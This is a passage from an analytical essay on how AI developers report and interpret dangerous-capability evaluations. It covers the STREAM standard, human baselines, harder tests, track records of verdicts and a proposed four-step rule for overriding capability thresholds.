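The STREAM standard mainly helps readers interpret a score for themselves. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, the elicitation, the model's performance, the human baseline and the interpretation. Reviewers give each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28.

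Under this standard, a developer has to give the human baseline in its own report, even if someone else has published it. It also has to describe the experts, how long they had and what resources they could use. OpenAI would have had to report FutureHouse's human score of about 79% next to o1-preview's 81%, or explain why it gave no human baseline.

The developer also has to report results under other test conditions, such as with different tools, or state that it tried none. If Meta had done so in April 2024, readers would have known that its low hacking scores came from a single set-up. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both average and best scores in most cases, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than a low average. They also ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. In their example, three of eight team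 members dissent, and the developer reports each dissenter's argument. A similar report for gpt-oss could have shown readers whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group thought the verdict was a close call.

The standard also warns that a developer without a human baseline may interpret a score by comparing it with another model's. As those comparison models improve, the comparison can hide how capable the new model has become, a problem McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 and Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with its predecessor both carry this risk.

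Full reporting makes a poor explanation for a high score easier to spot, but a developer can still explain the score away. The current version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it would need changes to cover laboratory trials or the surveys and expert interviews that now support many verdicts.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold details that are too dangerous to publish, provided an independent party sees them and confirms the relevant point in the report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that anyone can inspect, evidence that approved reviewers can inspect in confidence, and evidence that nobody outside the developer can inspect. Under its proposal, developers could mention the third kind as context but could not use it to claim that a model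 is below a threshold.

This principle is sensible because readers cannot tell whether hidden evidence could have produced an unfavorable verdict. But Vishwarupe and colleagues propose it for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Developers usually publish their verdicts in system cards, which no conference reviews, so the rule would cover most of the cases considered here only if a government or the companies themselves adopted it.

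### Harder tests

All of the remedies so far depend on the quality of the test. Suppose 70% of dangerous models but only 5% of harmless ones score high on a harder test. A high score has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises the reader's probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 78%. To cancel that score, an explanation would have to be 14 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, compared with three times in the earlier example. Harder tests make verdicts more accurate and leave developers with fewer plausible excuses for a high score.

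Low scores on the harder test are less reassuring, because 30% of dangerous models fail it too. They lower the reader's probability that the model is dangerous only to 7.3%, compared with 3.4% for low scores on the easier test. Developers therefore need both an easy test that would reassure them if a model failed it and a hard test that would alarm them if a model passed. If no existing model can pass the hard test, the developer can't tell whether models fail it because they aren't dangerous or because it is too difficult.

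A developer can also explain away a high score on one test by introducing a harder test afterwards without naming a pass mark. It can avoid this problem by naming the pass mark before it runs the harder test. Google DeepMind did not publicly do this for its harder cybersecurity challenges.

### Checking past verdicts

A public record of past verdicts would help readers decide how much to trust a developer's judgment. Developers would list each favorable verdict, their reasons for it and the results they expected from later tests. Others could then add new evidence, as Glazunov and Brand did by retesting GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's challenges, or as Hong and colleagues did by testing models that OpenAI and Anthropic had cleared.

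McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how much a model will improve over the next three to six months and when its successors might reach a threshold. Such predictions are easier to check than the claim that a model is safe. The absence of a biological attack is weak evidence that a favorable verdict was correct, since such attacks would probably be rare even if a dangerous model were available.

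Such records are still too short to establish much. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that nobody had a track record of forecasting AI capabilities from evaluations, and that there might be few generations of models in which to build one before models became dangerous. Suppose one developer's explanations of high scores are right 90% of the time and another's 70%. The first developer is only about twice as likely as the second to get three explanations right in a row, and about 12 times as likely to get ten right in a row. Developers could build a record faster by making several checkable predictions about each model.

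A record would mainly help readers, by showing which developers explain away scores for good reasons. It could also improve later verdicts if developers learned from their mistakes, and it might discourage weak explanations because someone would probably revisit them.

### The case against a fixed line

Fixed thresholds have often failed in the cases described so far. Meta was wrong about what would signal a hacking breakthrough, and the thresholds on LAB-Bench and SecureBio's virology test stopped being useful once models passed the human baselines. Developers can also game a threshold, and the people setting it cannot foresee every kind of evidence that will matter.

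Expert judgment has also sometimes led to more caution than the scores alone would have. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 although the model had stayed below the threshold in the uplift trial, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although the model's biology scores had hardly changed. A company that applied its thresholds mechanically might have cleared both models.

If crossing a strict line automatically meant months of delay, developers would also have a reason to set it so high that no model would reach it soon. The line would then make honest developers with good judgment give up useful evidence without preventing dishonest ones from getting a favorable verdict.

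These are good reasons to let experts override a line, but they don't justify hiding the override or leaving its reasons untested. Experts who notice that a test is outdated can usually say what results they would expect from a better one.

### A rule for overriding a line

A developer can keep its judgment and still let scores count against it by following four steps when a model crosses a line:

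1. It keeps the original line for that model, even if it plans to replace the line for later ones.
2. It reports that the model crossed the line.
3. It states why it believes the model is nevertheless below the capability threshold.
4. It names a new test, a date and a result that would show this reason to be wrong.

OpenAI could have used this rule in April 2025. If its threshold on ProtocolQA had been the experts' median of 42%, OpenAI would have reported that o3 crossed the threshold with 43% and that it suspected contamination. It would then have promised to remove the contamination, retest o3 by July, and treat the model as High if it still scored at least 42%. OpenAI later corrected the score, which fell below the median. The corrected score would have supported the April verdict more strongly if OpenAI had said beforehand what a score of 42% or more would mean.

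The rule would also have improved the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had discounted the tests the model passed, saying they were too short. It could have given the model longer projects typical of an entry-level researcher and named a success rate that would refute this explanation.

Some invented numbers illustrate what the follow-up test adds. After the high score in the original example, the reader thinks there is a 43% chance that the model is dangerous. On the follow-up test, 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would score high, and the rest would score low. A second high score would therefore raise the probability to 86%, and a low score would reduce it to about 14%.

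Two further conditions are necessary. First, the developer should treat the model as above the threshold until the new test is finished. Otherwise, it could benefit from choosing a slow test. If it plans to release the model's weights, it should wait for the result, since it cannot add safeguards to downloaded copies later. Second, the developer must not respond to another high score with another excuse and another test, because it could repeat this indefinitely. If the model reaches the result named in step four, the verdict must become unfavorable, at least as a precaution. McCaslin and colleagues set a less demanding standard, allowing developers to change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

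The rule applies only when a developer wants to keep a favorable verdict. Experts could still call for stronger safeguards while every score is below its line, as they did for Opus 4. The rule is therefore one-sided, and some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need. An unfavorable verdict will sometimes reflect a lack of evidence more than a dangerous model, so the developer should say when a verdict is precautionary. The one-sidedness is reasonable because harm from a mistaken favorable verdict falls largely on people who had no part in the decision.

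A developer can still game the test if it controls how hard it tries to get a high score. It should therefore fix the tools, number of attempts and amount of fine-tuning when it sets the threshold, and let an outside evaluator repeat some of the tests with more effort. If the threshold is too high for any model to cross, the rule never applies. Outsiders can notice this only if they know the threshold, as Ho and Berg did when they pointed out that Anthropic's threshold of fivefold uplift might be impossible to reach.
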